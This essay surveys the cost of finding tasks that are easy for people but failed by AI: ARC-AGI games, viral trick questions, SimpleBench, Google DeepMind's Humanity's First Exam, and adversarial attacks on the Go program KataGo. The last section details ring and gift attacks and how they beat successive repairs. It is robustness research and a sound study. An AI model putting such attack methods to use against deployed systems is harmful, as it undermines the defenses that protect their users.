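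The remaining difference is that people see the game as a picture, while models receive it as text. A Hacker News commenter suspected that people would score zero if they had to read the grids as text. Chollet jokingly replied that, for a fair comparison, robots could come to the testing center and use a screen and keyboard. The 97.1 percent on tr87 shows that success from text is possible in at least one game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* nevertheless argues that perception, more than planning, determines how well systems do.

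For anyone counting failures, the target model includes its harness. A team that had tested Sol only with the official software would have spent a lot to find many failures that disappeared with two changes in settings, which cost almost nothing.

### What would ARC-AGI-4 look for?

ARC Prize aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will address what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself.

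It is unclear whether such tasks would still be easy for people. A child can make up a game with a ball and a wall, but few people can come up with an idea that nobody has had before, and hardly anyone without training can improve an AI system.

Checking that humans can do the tasks would also become harder. A program can tell whether a player has won an ARC-AGI-3 game, and two winners out of ten are enough to show that people can do it. With an invention, someone would have to judge whether it is new and whether it works. Judges would add to the cost of every attempt and might disagree. ARC Prize has not yet published a human bar for ARC-AGI-4.

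The change of direction could mean that simple tasks that frontier models fail have become too hard to find, but ARC Prize has not said so. When it announced Astra's results, it declined to call the model AGI and noted that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. If ARC-AGI-4 tests inventions that most people could not produce, others will have to find out whether any tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI.

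## Trick questions found by individuals and by the public

ARC Prize needed a studio and nearly 500 testers to make its games, but many better-known failures came from one person typing a question into a chatbot, which costs almost nothing per try. These cases are weak evidence that anyone can find a task that humans find easy and the best models fail, because nobody recorded how many other questions people tried first. Retellings also often leave out which models failed, how often, and how people did on the same question.

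### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

In 2024, most chatbots answered that the word "strawberry" has two r's, when it has three. It is unclear who noticed this first, though *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for it. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, a blog post from August 10, 2024, took the question from a viral post on the social network Mastodon and reproduced the error. In the Mastodon conversation, ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", for a total of three, but still gave two as the count for the whole word.

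The usual explanation is that language models receive text as chunks called tokens rather than as individual letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) says that GPT-4's tokens for "strawberry" are "str", "aw" and "berry", and that a model has to learn from its training data which letters each token contains. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered correctly if the user had it list the letters first. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered correctly without that instruction but took about 22 seconds.

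It is safe to assume that people find the question easy, but this seems to be untested. Rabe and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Shin and Kaneko in which models did worse than people on spelling tasks in general.

It is also unclear when ChatGPT stopped failing the question. A commenter on Language Log's *AIs on Rs in “strawberry”* (2024) got the right number from ChatGPT on August 28, less than three weeks after the blogger got the wrong one. Yet ChatGPT's official account on X only announced on April 28, 2026 that it could "at long last" count the r's. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s...’ test* (2026) reports that users quickly replied with "cranberry", which also has three r's. One user got an answer of one, and the reporter got two from GPT-5.5.

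TechRadar suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer for "strawberry". A model could also have learned it from the many web pages that discuss the question, and a couple of tries aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. In either case, success on "strawberry" is poor evidence about other words. Rabe and colleagues showed this with a small model of their own that had been given extra information about spelling. It correctly counted three r's in "strawberry", but got 27 percent right on 2,450 questions about how often a letter occurs in a word.

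Weak models still fail at counting letters in general. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, open models from 2024, counted letters about as accurately as random guessing would. For stronger models, the evidence from 2026 is mostly a handful of words that people chose because a model got them wrong.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

The history of the car wash question is better documented. On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted that he had told chatbots he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that he asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk. The post then drew 943 comments on Hacker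 News.

Four days later, the company Opper published a test of 53 models. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 of them said to walk when asked once. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. About 20 percent of these 530 answers were correct.

The five reliable models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, so some of the best models could already answer the question in the week it became famous. The 53 models also included many older and smaller ones, which made the failure look more widespread than it was among frontier models. In a later poll of 50 models, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were still for walking.

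Opper also arranged for 10,000 people to answer the same question, and 71.5 percent chose to drive. Wunderlich writes that this beat 48 of the 53 models, but according to the published scores it beat 46. Most people therefore solve the question, but by a smaller margin than its reputation suggests, since random guessing between the two buttons would score 50 percent. Inattention probably explains many of the errors. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid trained raters $35 an hour to judge 100 scenarios with a similar hidden catch, and the raters chose the sensible action 96.5 percent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep.

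The models that failed had the relevant knowledge. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed, the model corrected itself in 95 percent of cases. Telling the model to state the situation and the task before answering raised its first-try score from zero to 17 out of 20.

The failure persisted longest in fast, cheap settings. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports 21 failures in 51 runs in ordinary chat windows on May 3. GPT-5.5 passed with its reasoning mode on and failed with it off, which may be why the TechRadar reporter was still told to walk after OpenAI announced that the problem was solved. With reasoning off, four versions of GPT gave the same wrong answer word for word. Horrocks concludes that they share a single response path, so counting them as four separate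 failures would be an exaggeration.

In July 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether ten models had learned the general point, using 16 scenarios in which something has to be at the destination, such as a car that needs new tires. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, GPT-5.4 was right 47 percent of the time, and the average across the ten models was 73 percent. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude Fable models.

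A model can get a perfect score on such questions just by learning that "drive" is the safe answer, but it will then also tell someone to drive when they only want to buy a gift card at the car wash. Li and colleagues therefore paired each of their 100 scenarios with a nearly identical one that lacked the catch. Opus 4.6 got every original right but chose the overcautious action in 18 percent of its answers to the altered versions, compared with 10 percent for the human raters. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart as well as the raters did.

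### From single questions to collections

A single trick question tests only one point, so several people have put together collections. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* was an early one, from 2024. *BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) is a similar set of 100 questions in 20 categories. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. On *BrainBench*, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3 percent.

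All eight models that Tang tested got three of the questions wrong on every attempt. These could be the most valuable items in the set, or their official answers could be wrong. Tang has no formal human baseline that would show which, so the 20 percent that the best model missed are also claimed, unverified failures.

Software can now do much of the work of writing trick questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had language models expand a set of hand-made examples into 1,145 questions that assume something impossible, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Other models checked that each question made sense and sounded natural. The researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed, and had software rewrite those that were too easy for it. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time,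 and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5 percent of the time.

Those scores are low partly by design, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the set does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. The marking is also strict. In another 21.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.5 noticed the problem but went along with the request, which counts as a failure. Even so, within five months of Kévin's post, researchers had gone from one question to more than a thousand of a related kind. Kamradt's view that a whole domain of failures is much harder to find than a single failure may be less true when a single failure can serve as a template and models write the questions.

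### SimpleBench, one author's private questions

Philip, who makes the YouTube channel AI Explained, created SimpleBench, which has lasted longer than either famous question. It now has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. In September 2024, *Simple Bench* reported that English-speaking people could score above 90 percent, while frontier models scored below 50. Experts from several fields had vetted the questions, and Philip kept them private so that models could not learn the answers.

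The measured human score was lower, at 83.7 percent. It comes from nine people who, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, answered only some of the questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4 percent in November 2025. The current SimpleBench page lists Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9 percent.

The 1.8-point difference is too small to support the human lead that the page still reports. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is a guess, the average of nine people would have a standard error of about 3 points. The models have roughly caught up with this group after about two years.

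Claude Fable still misses about 18 percent of the questions, and some of those may be easy for people. Finding out would require scores for each question from far more than nine people.

Volunteers have also tried to produce puzzles that humans find easy. *Let a thousand benchmarks bloom that are EASY for humans*, a blog post from the week ARC-AGI-2 came out, describes a University of Idaho project that adds a metaphorical clue to ARC-style grids. In one puzzle, a red dot moves along gray lines, and most people who saw it guessed the next position wrong. Given the clue "One step closer to freedom", they understood almost immediately that the dot was trying to escape. Writing these puzzles takes no technical skill, but the project had only about two dozen at the time. The post predicted that models would struggle with them, but a proper test was postponed until there were more.

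### The attempts nobody counts

Viral failures show that a weakness exists. They are a poor measure of discovery cost, because people post the questions that fool a model and forget the ones it answers correctly. The number of examples that reach the public depends on three things:

**public examples per day = prompts per day × failure rate × share of failures that people post**

More than a billion people use AI. Suppose each sends one prompt a day and models fail at something trivial once in a million prompts. That makes 1,000 failures a day. If users post one in a hundred of them, ten new examples appear daily, enough to give the impression that models fail constantly. If the failure rate then fell to one in 100 million, users would still encounter ten failures a day and post a new example about every ten days.

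If a model fails on one prompt in a million, a person working alone and typing in ordinary questions at random would need a million attempts on average to find a failure. At 30 seconds each, that is about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. A skilled searcher who targeted known weaknesses would need far fewer attempts, but nobody can work out how many fewer from the posts that succeeded.

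The equation also implies that a steady supply of viral failures is weak evidence that jaggedness is lasting. If people send ten times as many prompts while the failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the supply stays the same. It can even grow while models improve, if mocking chatbots becomes more popular and people post a larger share of the failures they find.

Once a question is famous, the results are still biased, because people share screenshots of the wrong answers. Models give different answers to the same prompt, so if 1,000 people try one that is right nine times out of ten, about 100 will get a wrong answer. A single correct answer can be just as misleading. Perplexity's Sonar passed Opper's first car wash test by arguing that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In the next ten runs it made the same argument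 but recommended walking every time.

Viral posts make good leads, and Google DeepMind used them as a starting point for Humanity's First Exam. To estimate discovery cost from this kind of search, people would also have to record every question the model got right.

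## Humanity's First Exam, 2026: a laboratory's search for elementary failures

Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam on November 24, 2026. Its search was more systematic than the ones behind the viral questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions instead of reusing famous ones and tested them on five models. Unlike most earlier searchers, they accepted a question that every model usually answered correctly, as long as at least one sometimes got it wrong.

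### From viral posts to 321 seeds

The team started from viral posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released frontier models making mistakes in five areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. The team left out image generation because it wanted answers it could grade objectively.

It then assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. Many of these needed several skills at once, so the team could not tell from a wrong answer which skill was missing. The team labeled the skills in each prompt and grouped them into 23 narrow sub-abilities. These include manipulating symbols strictly by rule while ignoring what they mean, and obeying an instruction that goes against the way a model would normally answer.

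For each sub-ability, the team wrote new prompts, called seeds. Each seed had to test only that sub-ability and pass three yes-or-no reviews. Simplicity meant that the task and the mistake were both easy to explain. Relatability meant that people could solve the task with common sense or perception, without expertise. Shock value meant that a frontier model's failure would look absurd given what the model was thought able to do. Seeds pass this last review more easily as models improve, because a counting mistake looks stranger in a model that can prove theorems.

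A seed also had to draw at least one wrong answer from a panel of five models, each of which attempted the question four times. The panel consisted of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small, fast Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The team applied this filter in May and June 2026, and 321 seeds met all the requirements.

The rule is loose because a question qualifies if any of its 20 runs fails, whereas Adversarial NLI ran each sentence once on one model. Suppose the four larger models answer a question correctly 99 percent of the time and Flash-Lite does so 80 percent of the time. The chance of at least one error in the 20 runs is about 65 percent. Without Flash-Lite it would be about 15 percent, so including the small model could have admitted many questions that the others rarely got wrong. If the rule had required one of the larger models to fail all four of its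 runs, this question would almost never have qualified.

### From 321 seeds to 136 families

The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family consists of a seed and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The exam therefore leaves out 185 of the 321 seeds, or 58 percent.

A human check probably removed some of the seeds. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four independent raters correctly answered each seed in the final set. The team may have dropped other seeds because it could not write three good variants or already had enough questions of that type. The reason affects the cost of finding a failure, because a seed dropped for lack of variants may still have been a human-easy task that models fail, unlike a seed that people got wrong.

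Three of the 23 sub-abilities have no families, including analogical reasoning of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Causal reasoning has two families, basic arithmetic has three and commonsense physics has four, while following constraints has 13. The low counts for analogy and arithmetic may be due to failures having become hard to find by 2026, or to how the team chose to balance the exam.

The requirement that at least three of four raters solve a question is fairly strict. A question that only one person in five can solve has about a 3 percent chance of passing, compared with 62 percent under ARC Prize's two-of-ten rule. A question that half of people can solve would still pass 31 percent of the time, so a few of the seeds may be harder for people than they seem.

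The questions are easy by ordinary standards, and the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. If that figure covers the 136 final seeds, the raters gave 50 wrong answers out of 544. No final seed had more than one wrong answer, so all four raters would have solved 86 seeds, and the other 50, more than a third of the set, would each have had one wrong answer.

### Right once and right every time

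Because a model picks its words partly at random, its failures can be consistent, meaning that it gets a question wrong on all or nearly all runs, or occasional, meaning that it gets the question wrong only now and then. A single run can't tell these apart, so Kelly and colleagues used three measures. Pass@1 is the share of single runs that are correct. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four runs is correct, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. For a model that answers a question correctly with probability *p*, independently on each run:

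**pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴**

**pass^4 = p⁴**

A model that is right 97 percent of the time will almost certainly be right at least once in four runs, since the chance of four errors is less than one in a million. But it will be right all four times only 88.5 percent of the time (0.97^4). The exam's main score, family pass^4, is stricter still because it requires 16 correct answers, from four runs of each of the four prompts in a family. The table shows what each measure would give if every run were independent and every prompt equally hard.

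| Correct on a single run (pass@1) | At least one of 4 (pass@4) | All 4 (pass^4) | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Pass@4 falls well below 100 percent only when failures are nearly consistent. It barely distinguishes a model that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 99 percent of the time, although anyone who leaves a model to work unsupervised would notice the difference. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap.

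Humanity's First Exam tested 18 models. The top five scored 96 to 98 percent on a single run and 100 percent on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8 percent on family pass^4. Faisal gives some individual scores. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8 percent on a single run and 92.4 percent on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon followed, with 97.3 and 96.8 percent on a single run. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5 percent on family pass^4. On the same measure, Claude Fable 5.2, which had the best score on ARC Prize's games with the standard harness, scored 73.7 percent. The weakest model scored 18.6 percent, even though its family pass@4 was at least 98.5 percent.

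Press coverage makes the best model, Astra, sound worse than it is. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that Astra still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong. It got about one answer in 45 wrong, and one in thirteen is the share of families in which it made at least one mistake.

The scoring also penalizes small slips heavily. The team ran each prompt six times and probably averaged over the possible sets of four runs, since 92.4 percent of 136 is not a whole number of families. If so, a model that gave one wrong answer out of 24 for a family would lose two-thirds of the credit for that family.

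### A few bad families

Astra scored 97.8 percent on single runs. If its errors had been spread evenly over the exam, its family score would have been about 70 percent. It was 92.4 percent, so the errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. Astra got 2.2 percent of its answers wrong and lost 7.6 percent of the family credit, so in the families where it made any mistakes, it got up to 29 percent of the answers wrong.

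With an error rate of that size, the model might always fail one of the four variants, or it might fail each of them about a quarter of the time. A family pass@4 of 100 percent may not rule out consistent failure on one variant, if one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough. But Astra's single-run score of 97.8 percent means that it can have failed at most about 12 of the 544 prompts on every run. For a model that scored 96 percent, the limit is about 22. The true numbers are probably lower, since some of the errors must have been on prompts that the model sometimes answers correctly.

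On a single try, the best models scored 96 to 98 percent, above the human raters' 90.8 percent. The comparison is loose because the raters' score covers only the seeds, while the models' scores also include the variants. But the selection should have favored the raters, because it excluded any seed that two of the four raters got wrong and kept only seeds that at least one model had failed.

There is no human score to compare with the models' 85.8 percent average for family pass^4. A person who was right 90.8 percent of the time, independently on each question, would get 16 in a row only 21 percent of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, which would raise their score, but they might still not beat the models. The exam's evidence for a remaining weakness is therefore limited to the few families where a model errs often and people seldom do. Checking that evidence requires comparing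 models and people family by family, since an average can hide such families.

### Why pictures are still the problem

Rojas reports that 73 percent of wrong answers concern visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounts for 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects accounts for 23 percent. One public prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue, and models from several companies get it wrong.

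Errors are concentrated in prompts with images partly because 316 of the exam's 544 prompts, or 58 percent, include one. Even allowing for that, a model was at least twice as likely to err on a prompt with an image as on one without. If the 73 percent figure pools all 18 models, it also mostly reflects the weaker ones, which made most of the errors.

Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped models much less with vision than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the visual errors happen before the reasoning starts. A model that has misread the third letter as red will still answer red however long it reasons, whereas a model that has miscounted the letters in a written word can list them and count again. A user can therefore reduce many of the text failures by paying for more reasoning, but reducing the visual ones will probably require models with better vision.

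Better tools might also be enough to fix these failures. The models answered each question in a single exchange, without web search or the ability to run code. Kelly and colleagues chose these conditions so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. But a model that can run code could enlarge the part of the picture that contains the sign and read each letter separately. Changes to the harness removed many of the failures on ARC Prize's games, but we can't tell from the exam's scores how many of the visual failures better tools would remove.

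Vision was already a weak point in 2021, when question writers fooled an image model with more than a third of their questions. The best models' error rate on this exam is far lower, even though the team looked for questions that models fail. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 2021 writers could adapt their questions to the model as they tested it, and most of the models in the 2026 test were newer than the panel the team used to choose its seeds.

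### Had elementary failures become scarce?

The loose entry rule suggests that consistent failures had become hard to find. The team had reason to prefer questions that GPT-5.5 always got wrong, if it could find enough of them, because they would have been more shocking than questions that a small model got wrong once in four tries. The scores at launch also suggest that consistent failures were scarce. Frontier models began near zero on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but the best ones began with nearly everything right on single runs of this exam, and only a stricter way of scoring left them much room to improve.

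However, the team set out to measure reliability, and occasional failures are useful for that. It may therefore have chosen a loose rule without ever trying a stricter one. About five months also passed between the choice of seeds and the launch. Some questions that GPT-5.5 failed consistently in May could have been easy for GPT-6.2 Astra by November, in which case the launch scores would understate how many consistent failures the team found.

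The 321 seeds suggest that occasional failures were still fairly easy to find. The paper has nine authors, and May and June 2026 had 43 working days. If all nine had done nothing else for those two months, each seed would have taken 1.2 person-days, and each seed in the final exam 2.8. The real figures are probably lower, since the nine presumably had other work, unless many people outside the author list helped to write seeds. Even 1.2 days is much longer than the 81 minutes that crowdworkers needed to fool ELECTRA in 2021, but it is an upper estimate, and the result is an elementary question that made a 2026 model fail.

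These two readings could both be right. In describing how the team chose its seeds, the paper gives the number of candidates that passed but not the number that all five models answered correctly on all 20 runs, so the failure rate can't be calculated. If there were 80 of the latter, about four in five of the otherwise suitable candidates made a model fail, and occasional failures were common. If there were 10,000, only about 3 percent did, and even occasional failures had become rare. Candidates that the reviewers rejected as too complicated or not shocking enough belong in a separate count, because their rejection is not evidence about the models.

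That number would cover only occasional failures. To measure consistent ones, the team would also need to report how many candidates a larger model got wrong on all four of its runs. The team must have had these results to apply its rule, so publishing them would take little work.

The exam's public contest could provide a second estimate. It runs until December 15 on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, and Rojas notes that the $50,000 in prizes is Kaggle merchandise, not cash. As with viral posts, though, entrants can leave out the questions that models got right.

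*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the source of the wordplay in the name of Google DeepMind's exam, does have a published count of candidate questions. It is a set of questions at the frontier of expert knowledge. The Decoder reports that its organizers tried 70,000 questions on leading models, that 13,000 proved too difficult for the models, and that 3,000 made the final set after human experts had refined and reviewed them. That is 5.4 candidates for each question that was too difficult for the models and 23 for each one in the exam. The best contributions earned payments of $500 to $5,000. Because those questions were hard for nearly everyone, these ratios can't stand in for the missing ratio for *Humanity's First Exam*.

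## Go programs and chatbot safeguards: how long expert attackers need after each repair

Google DeepMind chose its questions once and did not look for new failures after model makers had fixed the old ones. Researchers studying the board game Go kept looking for new failures after fixes for about two years, and they recorded how much computing each new attack took. They attacked KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beats KataGo almost every time but loses to human amateurs.

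KataGo is a useful test of whether great overall ability removes elementary failures, because it plays Go so much better than people do. It is not a language model, though, and it can only play Go.

### An opponent that amateurs can beat

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control the most territory. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from those suggestions. KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before each move.

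The attacking program learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run any position through KataGo's network to predict the reply, but had no access to the network's internal values. An untrained attacker would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions. They moved it up to a stronger version whenever it won often enough, and later let KataGo search more.

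A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day), or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

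The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and produced a much more serious attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

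The ring attacker took 2,223 GPU-days and about a million games to train. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers the figure to 10 percent. About half as much training was nearly enough, since an earlier version of the attacker won 94 percent of games at 4,096 positions per move after 1,206 GPU-days.

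The human testing was less thorough than for the ARC puzzles. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, describes how Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, convincingly beat the ring attacker. The attacker was at a disadvantage because it was predicting KataGo's moves, not a human's. Novices also beat it after the team put it on a public Go server for a month. There was no panel of testers, and anyone who wants to try has to know the rules of Go. The comparison is therefore with amateur players rather than the general public, but amateurs are still vastly weaker than KataGo.

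Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Although the attack was hard to find, people could easily copy it once it existed. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

### KataGo's repairs and the attacks that followed

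In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as people online found other versions of the attack. By May 2023 the original attacker could not win any of 50 games against a KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, the attacker began to win again.

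In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) went on to attack two later versions of KataGo. The table shows how the ring attack fared after these repairs. "Extra training" is the computing used to train each new attacker, excluding what was used for the attacker it started from. The share of KataGo's training is based on total computing, including that used for the earlier attackers.

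| KataGo version | Extra training (GPU-days) | Total as a share of KataGo's training | Attacker's wins, 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins, 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | 2,223 | 10% | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 9% | 75% | 56% |

The researchers also found a different kind of attack against the December 2023 version. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but its success rate fell sharply above about 1,000 positions. Its total training was 6 percent of KataGo's.

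In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's practice games. By May the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attacker's from 91 to 0 percent. The researchers then trained the attacker in the last row, which makes a larger, oblong ring and won three-quarters of its games.

### Nine rounds of repair and a different network

KataGo's developers used few attack positions in training because they had to protect the program's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues trained their own copy more heavily against attacks. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the copy, with 18 percent of its practice games played against the latest attacker, and then trained the attacker against the repaired copy.

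Each repaired copy learned to beat the attacker it had practiced against and those from all earlier rounds. The researchers then trained another attacker against the final copy, and this attacker still won 59 percent of games at 4,096 positions per move and 42 percent at 65,536. The repairs also made the program somewhat weaker. At 4,096 positions per move, the final copy lost 66 percent of its games to the original KataGo, although it remained clearly superhuman.

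For their remaining defense, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, which seemed a plausible reason for KataGo to misjudge a ring that covers half the board. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers estimate that the new network plays at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

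Changing the network did not remove the weakness. The original attacker, which had never played the new program, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 positions per move. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 positions per move. That amount of computing is large compared with the 563 GPU-days that went into the new program, but small compared with KataGo's training.

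Weaknesses don't always fade as a system improves. Tseng and colleagues also tested the transformer at many points during its training, and it became more vulnerable to the ring attack as it became stronger at ordinary Go. The vulnerability showed no sign of declining.

### Did the next attack cost more?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defenses increased the computing needed for a successful attack. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project for a general audience, draws the same conclusion. But in Tseng and colleagues' figures for KataGo's own repairs, the extra training per new attack fell from 1,155 GPU-days to 293, while the attacks' win rate rose from 47 to 75 percent. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, the cost fell from about $28,000 to $7,000.

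The searchers were improving too, so this doesn't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. The attackers in the last two rows started from the May 2023 attacker, which had already trained for 3,378 GPU-days. The researchers had also corrected some of their training settings by 2024. They think the attack on the December 2023 version was slow because they raised the difficulty too gradually and because the attacker happened to settle on a narrow form of the ring that was hard to improve.

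The fall in attack compute as a share of KataGo's training compute is also misleading. KataGo's total training almost doubled between June 2022 and May 2024, which lowers the percentage even if an attack uses the same amount of compute. The May 2024 attacker's total would be 17 percent of KataGo's 2022 training, rather than 9 percent.

The nine-round experiment gives better evidence of a rise in the compute the attacker needed. In the first round, the attacker needed about 238 GPU-days to progress to a KataGo that examined 1,024 positions per move. In the ninth, it needed 1,005 GPU-days to progress to one that examined only 512. In several rounds in between, the researchers stopped while the attacker was still struggling against a program that hardly searched. The comparison is rough because they also changed the settings and demanded a higher win rate in the last round, but those changes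 alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold increase for a weaker result.

An attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds had even more trouble. It started from an early, half-trained version of the original attacker and received 1,401 GPU-days of training in all. It won 81 percent of games against the final copy at 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096. Before any ring repairs, an attacker with less training had won 94 percent at 4,096. More training might have helped, since progress in these runs comes in jumps. The original attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked.

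Finding a successful attack therefore took more effort for someone starting nearly from scratch against a program that searched deeply, but not clearly more for a team that could build on its last successful attack. In both cases, the effort remained feasible for a research group.

Repairing a known failure took far less compute than finding the next one. Over the nine rounds, the repairs took 282 GPU-days and the attacks 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that generating attacks with less compute might let a defender train against enough of them to remove the weakness. Until someone tries this, easy repairs offer little reassurance, because an attacker needs only one version of the ring that the defender has not anticipated.

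Pelrine's attempts to copy the new attacks give a rough idea of how much effort they take a person. Pelrine needed more than 20 tries to reproduce the attack trained against the December 2023 version, with KataGo examining 512 positions per move. The larger ring developed for the May 2024 version worked on the third try, with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. The transformer was the easiest target, even when it examined 65,536. The gift attack worked only when KataGo did almost no searching. These counts leave out the effort of discovering the attacks, since Pelrine had the programs' games to learn from.

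### A few bugs or an endless supply

Before the follow-up study, a commenter on the 2023 post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might handle rings almost correctly, with one or two bugs that some extra training would remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone could always train a new attacker, however many the developers fixed.

For rings, the evidence up to 2024 suggests that there are a huge number of weaknesses. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explains that ring positions differ in many ways that affect the program's play, such as the size of the ring, whether the stones inside it can survive, and how much room each group has left, and that these combine into an enormous number of cases. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice at any of them, and what it learns from other fights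 does not carry over well enough. An attacker who finds one combination that works has no reason to look for others.

An amateur can solve all these combinations the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The task is easy for people because they can learn this general rule from a single explanation, while KataGo had to practice each variation.

New kinds of failure were much rarer than new rings. The follow-up study found only one new kind, the gift attack, which worked only when KataGo searched fairly little. One attacker trained against the nine-round copy started from a version that did not use rings, but it learned to use them anyway. This fits Kamradt's experience that single failures are easier to find than whole new domains, although one domain here contained an apparently unlimited supply of failures.

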